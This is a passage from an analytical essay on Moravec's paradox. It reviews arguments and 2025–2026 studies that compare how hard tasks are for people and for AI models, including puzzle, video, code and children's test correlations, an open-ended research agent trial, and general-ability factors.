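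The predicted order was also wrong about object recognition. Machines became good at it about ten years before they could hold a fluent conversation, and more than ten years before they won gold at the olympiad. Object recognition is far older than language or mathematics, so evolutionary age alone would have put it last. Erdil's version can account for this, because he also expects earlier automation wherever AI systems can train on much more data than a person sees, and photographs were plentiful. But a forecaster then has to weigh age against data, and Erdil gives no formula for doing so. Narayanan takes the episode as a practical warning that people who feel safe from robots because robotics is "hard" could be surprised just as suddenly.

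Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story itself. Moravec accepted that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it. If so, Narayanan suggests, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn easily. The programs Moravec praised did well only in small worlds with completely specified rules, and failed on real problems. One of them was STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Reasoning about open-ended matters needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. The calculus programs were therefore evidence that calculus is easy for machines, but much weaker evidence that reasoning in law or science is. Narayanan also argues that the paradox is appealing because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both.

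Erdil doesn't think the order is completely reversed. He wrote that he wanted to counter the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on fundamentally similar principles. In his view, the two kinds of difficulty would be correlated if natural selection hadn't improved some human skills so much more than others.

An example with invented numbers shows what this implies. Suppose that picking up a block has an underlying difficulty of 9, an olympiad problem 6 and a school algebra problem 3, and that machines face these underlying difficulties. Suppose also that evolution has taken 8 points off the block for people and nothing off the mathematics, so people face difficulties of 1 for the block, 3 for the algebra and 6 for the olympiad problem. The block is then easiest for people and hardest for machines, but the algebra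 is easier than the olympiad problem for both. The rank correlation between human and machine difficulty over the three tasks is -0.5.

A forecaster who accepts this version of the view should expect human difficulty to predict AI difficulty among tasks that evolution has shaped about equally, but not between an evolutionarily old skill and a new one.

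## The view that machine difficulty has its own causes

On a third view, how hard a task is for people gives little information about how hard it is for machines. The rank correlation between the two over a wide mix of tasks would be close to 0, so machines would follow neither the human order of difficulty nor its reverse. Learning that most people fail at a task would barely change a forecast of when machines will manage it.

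Even Erdil, who defends a version of the reversed order, grants at the start of his essay that human difficulty "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, goes further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that the paradox is really about which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and can't predict which problems will be easy for AI.

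### The selection argument

One way to test the paradox is to measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then compare the two. The result depends on which tasks are in the sample, and Narayanan thinks researchers choose almost entirely tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

Playing soccer is his example of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Researchers are interested in it because people show it can be done. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for AI, and companies invest heavily in it because it makes their users more productive. Hardly anyone discusses tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, though programmers solve thousands of them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, also get little attention, because there is almost no progress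 to report.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each kind, and researchers discuss all 50 mismatched tasks but only 5 of each matched kind.

| Kind of task | All tasks | Tasks researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, easy for AI | 25 | 5 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people, hard for AI | 25 | 5 |
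| Correlation | 0 | -0.67 |

The correlation is the product of the two matched counts minus the product of the two mismatched counts, divided by the square root of the product of four totals: tasks easy for people, hard for people, easy for AI and hard for AI. For the full set, the correlation is 0 because 25 × 25 - 25 × 25 = 0. For the discussed tasks, each total is 30, so the correlation is (5 × 5 - 25 × 25) / 900 = -0.67. Someone who knew only these tasks would think that 83% of what is hard for people is easy for AI (25 out of 30), when the true share is 50%.

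Selection can also hide a positive relationship. If there were 35 tasks of each matched kind and 15 of each mismatched kind, the true correlation would be 0.4. Keeping all the mismatched tasks but only a fifth of the matched ones would make it -0.36. The argument therefore shows that the familiar examples are poor evidence for a reversed order, but not that the true correlation is 0.

It is also unclear what "all tasks" would mean. Someone could list any number of trivial tasks, and adding 975 that are easy for both humans and AI to the original 100 would raise the correlation from 0 to 0.48 without revealing anything about machines. A forecaster could avoid this problem by considering only tasks that AI can't yet do, but those tasks are all hard for AI today, and the table doesn't show which will become easy first. *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), which accompanies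 a book Narayanan co-wrote, contains an earlier version of the selection argument and offers little hope of finding any criterion for which unsolved tasks will turn out to be easy.

Memory could produce the same bias even if researchers chose their problems at random. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They are more likely to remember that a computer can beat a chess grandmaster but can't pick up the pieces than that people and computers are both good at single-digit arithmetic, or that neither can reliably predict stock prices. People who remember mostly such contrasts will conclude that humans and machines have opposite strengths. These examples support only the weaker claim that tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for machines.

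Some readers of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published Narayanan's essay, thought he had missed the point. One commented that nobody meant the paradox to cover every task, and that it only expresses the irony that chess is trivial for a computer while filling a dishwasher is not. This reading protects the paradox from the selection argument, but makes it useless for forecasting how hard AI will find any task that isn't already among the examples.

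Another reader complained that soccer is hard to learn, and that web search is slow but easy for anyone who can read. Both complaints are fair, and they show that a task's row in the table can depend on whether "hard" means that people fail or that they need many hours.

### How much information human difficulty carries

Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox empirically, though at least one paper had tried to make it measurable. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) assesses US job tasks on four factors, including the amount of training data and the need for knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Another factor, how much human performance varies, represents the paradox and is much like the gap in Erdil's forecasting rule. Because the paradox is one factor among several, researchers can ask how much it adds to the others.

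Later measurements suggest that human difficulty partly predicts AI difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that people and AI models largely agreed on which puzzles were harder within each family, although the relationship turned negative when they pooled the families. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compares predictions of how hard each task would be for people with the scores of five AI models. Of the tasks predicted to be hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for the models, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. These differences make the predictions useful, though a forecaster who assumed that the easy tasks would be easy for AI would often have been wrong.

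If each kind of task has its own scale of difficulty, human difficulty could help predict which tasks of one kind a machine will fail, but hardly help when comparing tasks of different kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognising objects and manipulating symbols each have a scale from 0 to 10. People find level 8 easy and level 9 hard in recognition, but with symbols they find level 1 easy and level 2 hard. A machine at level 5 on both scales fails both recognition tasks and passes both symbol tasks, so human difficulty doesn't help predict its results. If the machine later reaches level 8.5 in recognition, it will pass the easier recognition task and fail the harder one, as a person of middling skill would.

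In this picture, human difficulty helps predict what a machine will find hard only while the machine's ability lies between what people find easy and what they find hard. If that range is narrow, a machine may quickly go from failing at nearly everything in a family of tasks to passing nearly everything. The picture doesn't help predict when machines will enter the range.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that researchers can specify precisely and grade automatically, and can therefore overstate or understate what AI systems do in real use. A correlation between human and AI difficulty calculated from benchmarks might not hold for tasks that are hard to specify or grade in this way.

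### What makes a task hard for a machine

Narayanan's main suggestion is that tasks are harder for machines in open-ended domains, such as law and scientific research, than in closed ones such as chess, where the rules specify everything. He cites IBM's Watson as a system that excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings that differed from its training.

He also suggests that a lack of fast and accurate checking may hold AI back. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but a program that writes millions of legal arguments has no comparable way to learn which ones are good. A third possible limit is knowledge. An AI system can't quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning if nobody has discovered the medical facts it needs.

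Narayanan presents these as possibilities and adds that the same factors limit human reasoning. This seems to conflict with the claim that human difficulty carries little information about machine difficulty. If slow feedback and missing knowledge make a task hard for both people and machines, human and machine difficulty should be positively correlated wherever those factors dominate. Stock prices, for example, are hard for both to predict, for much the same reasons. The selection argument gives this idea some support because it relies on many tasks being hard for both.

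A reader's comment under the essay adds another possible cause, the amount of information needed to describe a situation. Four bits are enough to record what stands on each of a chessboard's 64 squares, so 32 bytes describe the whole position. No practical amount of storage would hold the full physical state of a flower. Robots have to deal with physical objects like flowers, which would make their work hard even if evolution had never improved human eyesight. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because a robot that picks flowers can ignore nearly all of that state.

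The causes may also depend on the kind of machine. Five years before Moravec's book, Newell (1983), one of the founders of AI research, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and recognition is hard. He traced the myth to a split between two groups of researchers in the late 1950s. Those who wrote symbol-manipulating programs worked on games, theorems and puzzles, while those who built early neural networks and other systems based on continuous quantities worked on recognising letters, speech and images. Each group had picked the tasks that its own systems could approach most easily. The first group considered recognition intellectually shallow compared with its own work, and Newell thought the myth grew out of that attitude.

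According to Newell, even then machines had no single order of difficulty, because symbolic programs and neural networks had different strengths. According to the *AI Snake Oil* exercises, Moravec's explanation has a similar weakness, because it was about how hard human skills are to reverse-engineer, and engineers now mostly let systems learn from examples instead. A change of method can reorder which tasks are harder for machines without changing the order for humans.

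### Alarm about reasoning, comfort about robots

Narayanan thinks that belief in the paradox has caused two practical mistakes. The first is alarm about reasoning. People who think reasoning is a single skill that suits computers see AI succeed at chess and expect it to be superhuman soon at running a company or a government. He blames this belief for promises that trillions of dollars of data centres will lead to a cure for cancer, for proposals to fund AI science at the expense of human scientists, and for the fear that leaders will have to hand important decisions to AI.

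The second mistake is false comfort about robots. People who expect robotics to stay hard also expect job losses and safety risks from robots to be far off, and he brings up the sudden progress in computer vision to counter this.

The warning about robots follows directly from the view that nobody knows which tasks AI will master next. The warning about reasoning needs more support, because if no criterion reliably predicts what machines will find hard, a sudden breakthrough in open-ended reasoning is as possible as one in robotics. Narayanan accepts this and writes that he could be wrong about reasoning. But much of his work relies on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, which is a forecast about capabilities and needs its own evidence.

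### Whether open-ended reasoning is still unsolved

In January 2026, Narayanan described AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields as "still very much unsolved". But Wang and colleagues take AI breakthroughs later that year on long-standing open problems in mathematics as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers.

Narayanan's defenders can answer that mathematics is an unusual science. Nobody knows the solution to an open problem in advance, but the rules of proof are fixed, and other people or programs can check a finished proof. This answer is reasonable, but if they call a field closed whenever AI succeeds in it, no result could count against the claim. A fair test needs a field they would have called open-ended before seeing the result.

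Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, ran such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, and further credits for computing. The original authors then graded each of the agent's papers as if it were a conference submission.

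The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. Both papers were still clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, often after testing an idea on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They also left more than half of the model credits unspent.

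AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is decent evidence that open-ended research was still much harder for AI than well-specified engineering in the summer of 2026. However, the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and might have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate could have influenced the study, but they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures.

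AI has done better in blind peer review. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues give this result little weight because developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and because reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

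The study is weaker evidence about how long the difficulty will last. Better training or agent software might fairly soon fix some of the failures, such as exceeding the page limit and stopping with time and money left, which don't seem to come from working in a field where good answers are hard to recognise. The agents' poor judgment about what counts as convincing evidence fits Narayanan's explanation better, since such judgment can't be graded quickly.

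### Adapting instead of forecasting

Narayanan advises people to stop trying to predict capabilities. He argues that a breakthrough takes time to change society, and he thinks people want such predictions because they assume the change will be almost immediate. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Policymakers had more than 15 years after Waymo's first tests on public roads to decide how to compensate drivers who would lose work, and he thinks they wasted most of that time. He would rather societies get better at shaping and adapting to technology they already know is coming.

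This is sensible advice for someone planning for job losses, but it still requires some forecasting. One reader of the essay asked how anyone knows which technology is certain to come, and recalled that until recently people had been giving up on driverless cars. Deciding that a working prototype will eventually become a common product is still a forecast, though an easier one than predicting the prototype.

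Forecasting when AI will gain a capability is also different from forecasting how quickly people will adopt it. The history of electric motors doesn't help a company predict when its next model could do AI research on its own, because the company can use the model in its own offices on the day training ends. The same is true of any capability that matters as soon as a single group has it.

Narayanan and Kapoor do consider such questions in their own research. They plan to repeat their test of research agents regularly, partly to learn how quickly the current limitations can be overcome. They also give a reason, independent of adoption, to expect slow progress. If AI makes half the work in a research project 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes only about twice as fast, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 1.98. But to use this argument in a forecast, they would have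 to know which parts of research will stay slow, and for how long.

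## How closely human and machine difficulty match when both are measured

Of the three views, one predicts a correlation close to 1 between human and machine difficulty, one a negative correlation, and one a correlation near 0. Researchers can test these predictions by giving people and AI systems the same items, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. The most informative study used 100 puzzles and found a correlation of roughly 0.6 among puzzles of the same kind but roughly -0.4 across all the puzzles.

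### One set of puzzles, two opposite answers

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 puzzles in each of five families:

- arithmetic: combine four whole numbers to make exactly 24
- mazes: find a shortest path through a small grid
- rooks: place tokens on a board with forbidden squares so that no two share a row or column
- Minesweeper: use number clues to find a hidden square that must be safe, or one that must hold a mine
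- Sudoku: find a square where a given digit can legally go

In June 2026, 104 US adults each attempted all 100 puzzles, with two minutes and up to four tries per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received the same puzzles as pictures. Each model answered every puzzle 100 times on a low reasoning setting, with one try each time and no tools.

People got 90.5% of the puzzles right, and at least 98% of the models' answers were valid. Because there were so few failures, the researchers compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens the models used. They took logarithms of both and calculated the Pearson correlation, which depends on how far apart the items are as well as on their order.

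| Puzzle family | People and GPT | People and Claude | People and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Mazes | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rooks | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Minesweeper | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Sudoku | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Average of the five | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Within a family, the puzzles that took people longer mostly took the models more tokens too. Only two of the 15 correlations, Gemini's on arithmetic and GPT's on Sudoku, are low enough to be compatible with no relation. Both seem specific to the one model, because that model also correlated weakly with the other models on the same family. On Sudoku, for example, GPT's correlation was 0.32 with Claude and 0.24 with Gemini.

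The average correlations between human and model difficulty scores are about as high as anyone could reasonably expect, because a model's scores matched people's about as well as they matched another model's. Within families, the average correlations between models were between 0.60 and 0.72.

The result changed when Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles. The correlations between people and models were negative, from -0.51 to -0.32, while the correlations among the models were still high, from 0.76 to 0.88.

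### How both results can be true

An example with six items shows how agreement within families can turn into disagreement overall. The ranks are invented, and 6 is the hardest.

| Item | Rank for people | Rank for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Maze A | 1 | 4 |
| Maze B | 2 | 5 |
| Maze C | 3 | 6 |
| Arithmetic A | 4 | 1 |
| Arithmetic B | 5 | 2 |
| Arithmetic C | 6 | 3 |

The mazes have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, and so do the arithmetic items, so the rank correlation within each family is 1. But when all six items are ranked together, each item's human and machine ranks differ by 3. The squared differences add up to 6 × 9 = 54, and Spearman's formula gives a correlation of 1 - (6 × 54) / (6 × 35) = -0.54.

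The two influences can be separated by subtracting the average rank, 3.5, from every rank, multiplying each item's two results together, and adding up the products. The total is -9.5. Differences between items of the same family contribute +4 and the difference between the two families contributes -13.5, so the disagreement about families outweighs the agreement about items. Dividing -9.5 by 17.5, the largest total possible with six ranks, gives -0.54 again.

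The results for the real puzzles were similar. Of the five families, arithmetic took people the most time and every model the fewest tokens. Mazes took the models the most tokens but took people less time than the average puzzle. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to these two families, though Minesweeper was also easier than average for people and harder than average for GPT and Claude.

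Human difficulty is therefore useful for some predictions and misleading for others. For example, how long people take to solve two mazes can help predict which one will require more effort from a model, but the same comparison between a maze and an arithmetic puzzle will probably give the wrong answer.

### What may lie behind the reversal

The study's 100 puzzles came from only five families, so there is little evidence about how families compare. Replacing mazes with another family could have weakened or removed the negative correlation. Narayanan's warning about selection applies here, although deliberate selection is unlikely because Wang and colleagues chose puzzles with several correct answers to study which ones people and models pick.

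Mazes may also have taken the models more effort because all the puzzles were given as images. A model can easily read four numbers off an image, but it may have trouble seeing where a maze's walls are, as the best systems did in BabyVision. We can't tell from the results how much of the extra effort went into seeing the maze rather than solving it. If a maze typed out as text took far fewer tokens, the reversal would be mainly due to the models' difficulty with images.

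A third possibility is that seconds and tokens measure different things. A person can follow a path by eye, while a model that reasons in words may have to spell out the path square by square. It would then use many tokens even on a maze it would reliably solve.

There is some evidence that token counts reflect difficulty. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked language models to predict what short programs would output. The models tended to be less accurate on questions where they reasoned for longer, with a rank correlation of -0.52 between length and accuracy. They also cite earlier work in which reasoning length rose with the time people took on the same problems. But all of their own questions were about code, so their result better supports using token counts to compare similar problems than different ones, such as a maze and a sum.

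### Comparisons on other kinds of task

The pattern is different for physical prediction. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 computer-generated clips in eight scenarios, such as toppling dominoes and rolling objects. About 100 people per clip had predicted whether two objects would touch. The researchers compared these predictions with those of three neural networks trained on images or video. Each network was paired with eight versions of a small added component that turned its output into a yes or no.

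The best network, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time, almost the same as people at 74.2%. Yet the correlation between how hard a clip was for people and how hard it was for V-JEPA2 was only 0.38. On clips that fewer than half of the people got right, people averaged 30.7% and the network 50.4%. The network did about as well on these clips as flipping a coin would. People did worse than that because the clips misled them, and the network was not misled in the same way.

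The match is closer for whole scenarios than for single clips. When the eight scenarios are ranked by average accuracy, the rank correlation between people and V-JEPA2 is 0.69, and it is higher for the other two networks. Linking one object to another was the hardest scenario for people but the fourth hardest for V-JEPA2. Rolling and sliding was the easiest for people and the fourth easiest for V-JEPA2, though the researchers warn that rendering problems affect some of those clips.

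Comparing kinds of task raised the correlation for video but made it negative for puzzles. Part of the increase for video comes from averaging over 150 clips per scenario, which removes a lot of noise. The eight scenarios are also much more alike than arithmetic and mazes, because they all involve answering the same question about similar videos. Erdil's version of the reversed order allows for both results, since seeing a path is an old skill and arithmetic is a new one.

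Children's results are harder to reconcile with the puzzle study, where people and models agreed on difficulty within families of puzzles but not between them. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that take in text and pictures with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings, completing visual patterns, and recognising rotated shapes. Across tasks, difficulty for children and for models was positively correlated, and more strongly for the better models, though two random halves of the children agreed more closely with each other than with the models. Within a task, the correlations across items were mostly positive but small.

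Much of this conflict probably comes from what each study counts as one kind of task. Wang and colleagues' 20 mazes are much alike, whereas the children's mathematics task in Tan and colleagues' study ranges from recognising numbers and counting objects in pictures to fractions. Fractions and multiplication were hard for the children, while counting was hardest for the models. A single task in that study can therefore contain a reversal like the one between arithmetic and mazes, which lowers the correlation within the task.

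Floor and ceiling effects lower the correlation further. Every model scored close to chance on rotated shapes, so whether it got a particular item right was mostly luck. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the mathematics items in the analysis, which left no differences in difficulty to correlate with the children's. The positive correlation across tasks also comes from only six tasks, so it is no more reliable than the negative one from five puzzle families.

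Human and model difficulty match moderately well on text tasks. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave people and nine language models the same texts to classify, rank by relevance or compare for similarity. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. Because there are only 19 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.1 to 0.8 by the standard formula.

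The true agreement could be lower than 0.52, because wrong or ambiguous answer keys can make a task look hard for both people and models. On one task, which asked for the emotion expressed in a sentence, two people agreed only modestly and scored 45.8% against the official labels. El Assadi and colleagues blame the labels more than the people. The tasks also use different scoring methods, and a lenient method raises both human and model scores.

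Le and colleagues' main comparison used deliberately hard-to-read programs. These were five versions of each of 20 short functions, some with uninformative or misleading names and some with the order of steps disguised. Fifty computer science students had already predicted the outputs. Across the programs, the rank correlation between the students' accuracy and that of each of four reasoning models was 0.30 to 0.47, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for three models without reasoning training.

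Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the near-zero correlations. Phi-4 Mini, the reasoning model that best matched the students' order, got at most 6% right on each of the five versions, while the three models without reasoning training got between 9% and 23%. But the largest model had only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), and all seven were far behind the leading systems of 2026, so it would be risky to conclude that reasoning training generally brings machine difficulty closer to human difficulty.

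The students also differed in which versions they found harder. The most experienced got 40.5% right on the original programs and 55.6% on the versions with misleading names, while beginners fell from 34.2% to 26.3%. No model showed the same improvement as the experienced students. The groups were small, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but a correlation between models and people in general can hide real differences between novices and experts.

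### The measurements side by side

| Study | Items | People | Correlation between items | Correlation between kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100 puzzles in five families | 104 adults | 0.59 to 0.72 within families | Negative; -0.51 to -0.32 with all puzzles pooled |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 1,200 video clips in eight scenarios | About 100 per clip | 0.38 over all clips | 0.69, calculated from scenario averages |
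| Le and colleagues | 20 functions in five versions | 50 students | 0.30 to 0.47 for reasoning models, 0.02 to 0.10 for others | Only one kind of task |
| Tan and colleagues | Six cognitive tasks | 1,547 children | Mostly positive but small | Positive |
| El Assadi and colleagues | 19 combinations of task and language | One or two per task | Not measured | 0.52 |

The correlations between items are mostly positive, but none is close to 1. METR's correlation of about -0.9 looks much stronger, but its tasks varied far more in length than these puzzles, which all took less than two minutes.

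Noise also lowers these correlations. Suppose people and machines had exactly the same order of difficulty, but each measurement had a correlation of only 0.8 with a repeat of itself. The expected measured correlation between people and machines is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two repeat correlations, which here is 1 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8.

In the video study, noise in the human answers explains little of the gap between 0.38 and 1. Two random halves of the raters gave the same majority answer on 95.2% of the clips. Most of the mismatch must come from the network, either because its runs varied or because different clips were hard for it. Noise could explain much more of the mismatch in the code and text tasks, which relied on far fewer answers.

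The correlations between kinds of task are positive in some cases and negative in others. This is consistent with the view that each kind of task has its own difficulty for machines, and that human difficulty is informative mainly among tasks of the same kind. The mixed signs are harder to explain if humans and machines share a single order of difficulty, or if machines generally reverse the human order. The positive correlations for children and texts suggest that human difficulty may also carry some information between kinds of task.

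### Agreement among models

If machines have their own order of difficulty, different models should share it. In the puzzle study they clearly did. The models agreed even more closely over all 100 puzzles than within families of puzzles, because mazes took all three a lot of computation and arithmetic took little. Kordi and colleagues' results from thousands of language models also suggest a shared order. So an existing model is a better guide than a person when comparing different kinds of puzzles, at least for models of the same general type.

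The video networks agreed much less. Any two of them gave the same answer on about 72% to 77% of the clips, and V-JEPA2 gave the same answer as most people on 73.6%. By this measure, V-JEPA2 was about as close to people as to the other networks.

The networks' mistakes overlap somewhat. Of the clips that at least one of two networks got wrong, both got 41% wrong on average, while the same overlap between a network and people was 26%. But the clips the networks were unsure about overlapped by only about 12%.

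Li, Zheng and colleagues also report much higher agreement between runs of the same network, 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that networks of different designs find the same clips hard.

### Errors on easy items

Even a high correlation would not guarantee that a model is reliable on easy items. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in the *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that items that were easier for people were also easier for the language models of the time. But they found no level of difficulty at which the models stopped making errors, so users couldn't avoid errors by asking only easy questions.

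Later models have come close to such reliability on some kinds of task. Leading models gave valid answers to nearly all of Wang and colleagues' puzzles, and two of them made no errors on the children's mathematics items that Tan and colleagues analysed. But models still can't be assumed to do well on a task because people find it easy, since every model was close to guessing on the rotated shapes in the same children's battery.

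Questions about what other people know and perceive show a similar contrast. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions in 46 tasks, most of them adapted from psychological tests. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal speech. On questions about what someone else can perceive, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random.

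As expected, models did worse on questions about what one person believes about another's belief than on questions about a single belief. But Tong and colleagues conclude from their comparison with human judgments that Moravec's paradox may apply to these models. Their evidence includes how often human annotators agreed on the answer, which is an imperfect measure of difficulty because people may also disagree when a question is ambiguous. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which may have hurt them most on questions about who can see what.

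A model can also solve problems that people fail to solve. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles whose three clues point to different meanings of one Dutch word. *Advocaat*, for instance, can be a football coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog, or a lawyer. Nine native speakers provided three answers to each of 200 puzzles, and nobody solved 43 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 88.8%, so it missed about 22. Even if all of its misses were among those 43, it solved about 20 puzzles that none of the people did.

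However, three answers are weak evidence that a puzzle is hard. People were right about 54% of the time overall. If they had that chance on every puzzle, all three would fail on about 20 of the 200 by bad luck (0.46³ × 200 = 19.5), so some of the 43 puzzles are probably no harder than the rest.

### A measurement that would settle the question

A decisive study would need many more task families. If five families gave a correlation of -0.5 between average human difficulty and average machine difficulty, the 95% interval would run from about -0.96 to 0.68, so the true correlation could plausibly be negative or positive. With 100 families, the interval would run from about -0.63 to -0.34. The researchers should draw the families at random from a list compiled without looking at AI results, so that they can't favour striking contrasts.

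Each family could have 20 closely related items, and about 100 people should attempt each item. With 100 people, the standard error of a failure rate near 50% is 5 percentage points, compared with 29 points for three people. The full design would require 200,000 human answers, fewer than the 309,108 responses in Tan and colleagues' data.

The study should also measure difficulty the same way for people and models. Failure rates are the best choice, but they work only if the items are hard enough for some people and some models to fail. The study should therefore include weaker models as well as the leading ones. It should also record response times and token counts as a check. Models should receive visual items as pictures and, where possible, also as text, to distinguish failures to read the picture from failures to solve the problem.

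The researchers would then report the correlations within families and between family averages separately, correcting both for noise. If tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, both correlations should be close to 1. If the order is reversed between old and new skills, the correlation should be positive within families and negative between them. If each family has its own causes of machine difficulty, the correlation between families should be near 0, regardless of the correlation within them.

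Repeating the study with new models every year would test the weaker version of the shared order, in which the lag between families stays about constant. If some families catch up quickly while others hardly move, forecasters will need to know what makes each family hard for machines, which they can't infer from its difficulty for people.

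## Whether success at a hard task implies ability at easier ones

Forecasters rarely judge a task by its human difficulty alone, because they usually also know something about what AI systems have already done. Someone who hears that a system has won a mathematics olympiad medal may conclude that it can read a clock, since any person who won one could. That conclusion is safe for a person, but partly for reasons that don't apply to machines.

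### General ability in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, general ability, explained this. Researchers often estimate it by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. If ten tests were unrelated, this sum would account for little more than a tenth of the variation. In real sets of tests, it typically accounts for 40% to 60%, as Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Estimates of general ability from sets of tests that different researchers built independently correlate with each other above 0.95.

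Psychologists disagree about what this factor is. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy. Others think it arises because each test uses many small abilities and any two tests share some of them, or because abilities help one another develop during childhood. Whoever is right, someone who does very well on a mathematics test will probably do better than average on a vocabulary test too.

Nearly every adult can follow a recipe, so we would expect the same of a brilliant mathematician even if we knew nothing about their mathematics. The general factor adds very little to that expectation, and it leaves out much of what the task requires. A cook has to see the ingredients, handle them, and remember what is already in the bowl. Almost everyone who takes a mental test can do this, so these abilities cause few differences in scores for a statistical method to detect. A machine may lack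 any of them even if it does well on the tests.

### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thinks that observers regularly make the mistake of inferring an AI system's competence from its performance. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) used "performance" to mean success at a particular task and "competence" to mean the broader ability that we would infer if a person had done it.

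In the Econlib interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks gave the example of someone who isn't a native English speaker but writes good English captions for photographs, such as one of people playing frisbee in a park. We would expect this person to chat about the weather, know roughly how big a frisbee is, and look puzzled if told that frisbees are tasty. In 2014, a Google program wrote similar captions but couldn't answer any questions. Brooks had made the same argument about chess in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). Chess programs that beat every human player couldn't explain why a move was good, or teach a beginner except by playing against them.

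The frisbee example no longer applies to current chatbots, which can caption the photograph, estimate the size of the frisbee and explain why people don't eat frisbees. Google built its program for one task, while language models learn from text about almost everything, so success at one task is now better evidence of ability at others than it was in 2014.

But Brooks's principle doesn't depend on systems being narrow. In a January 2025 passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks wrote that the ways we guess what else a person can do don't work for other species or machines. Nearly all his examples are of people expecting too much. By the same reasoning, people could also expect too little of a system after watching it fail at something simple.

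### A general factor among language models

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. An early example is Ilić and Gignac's 2024 analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten widely cited benchmarks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered six kinds of creative work, and Krakauer analysed five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

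| Analysis | Models | Tests | Differences explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

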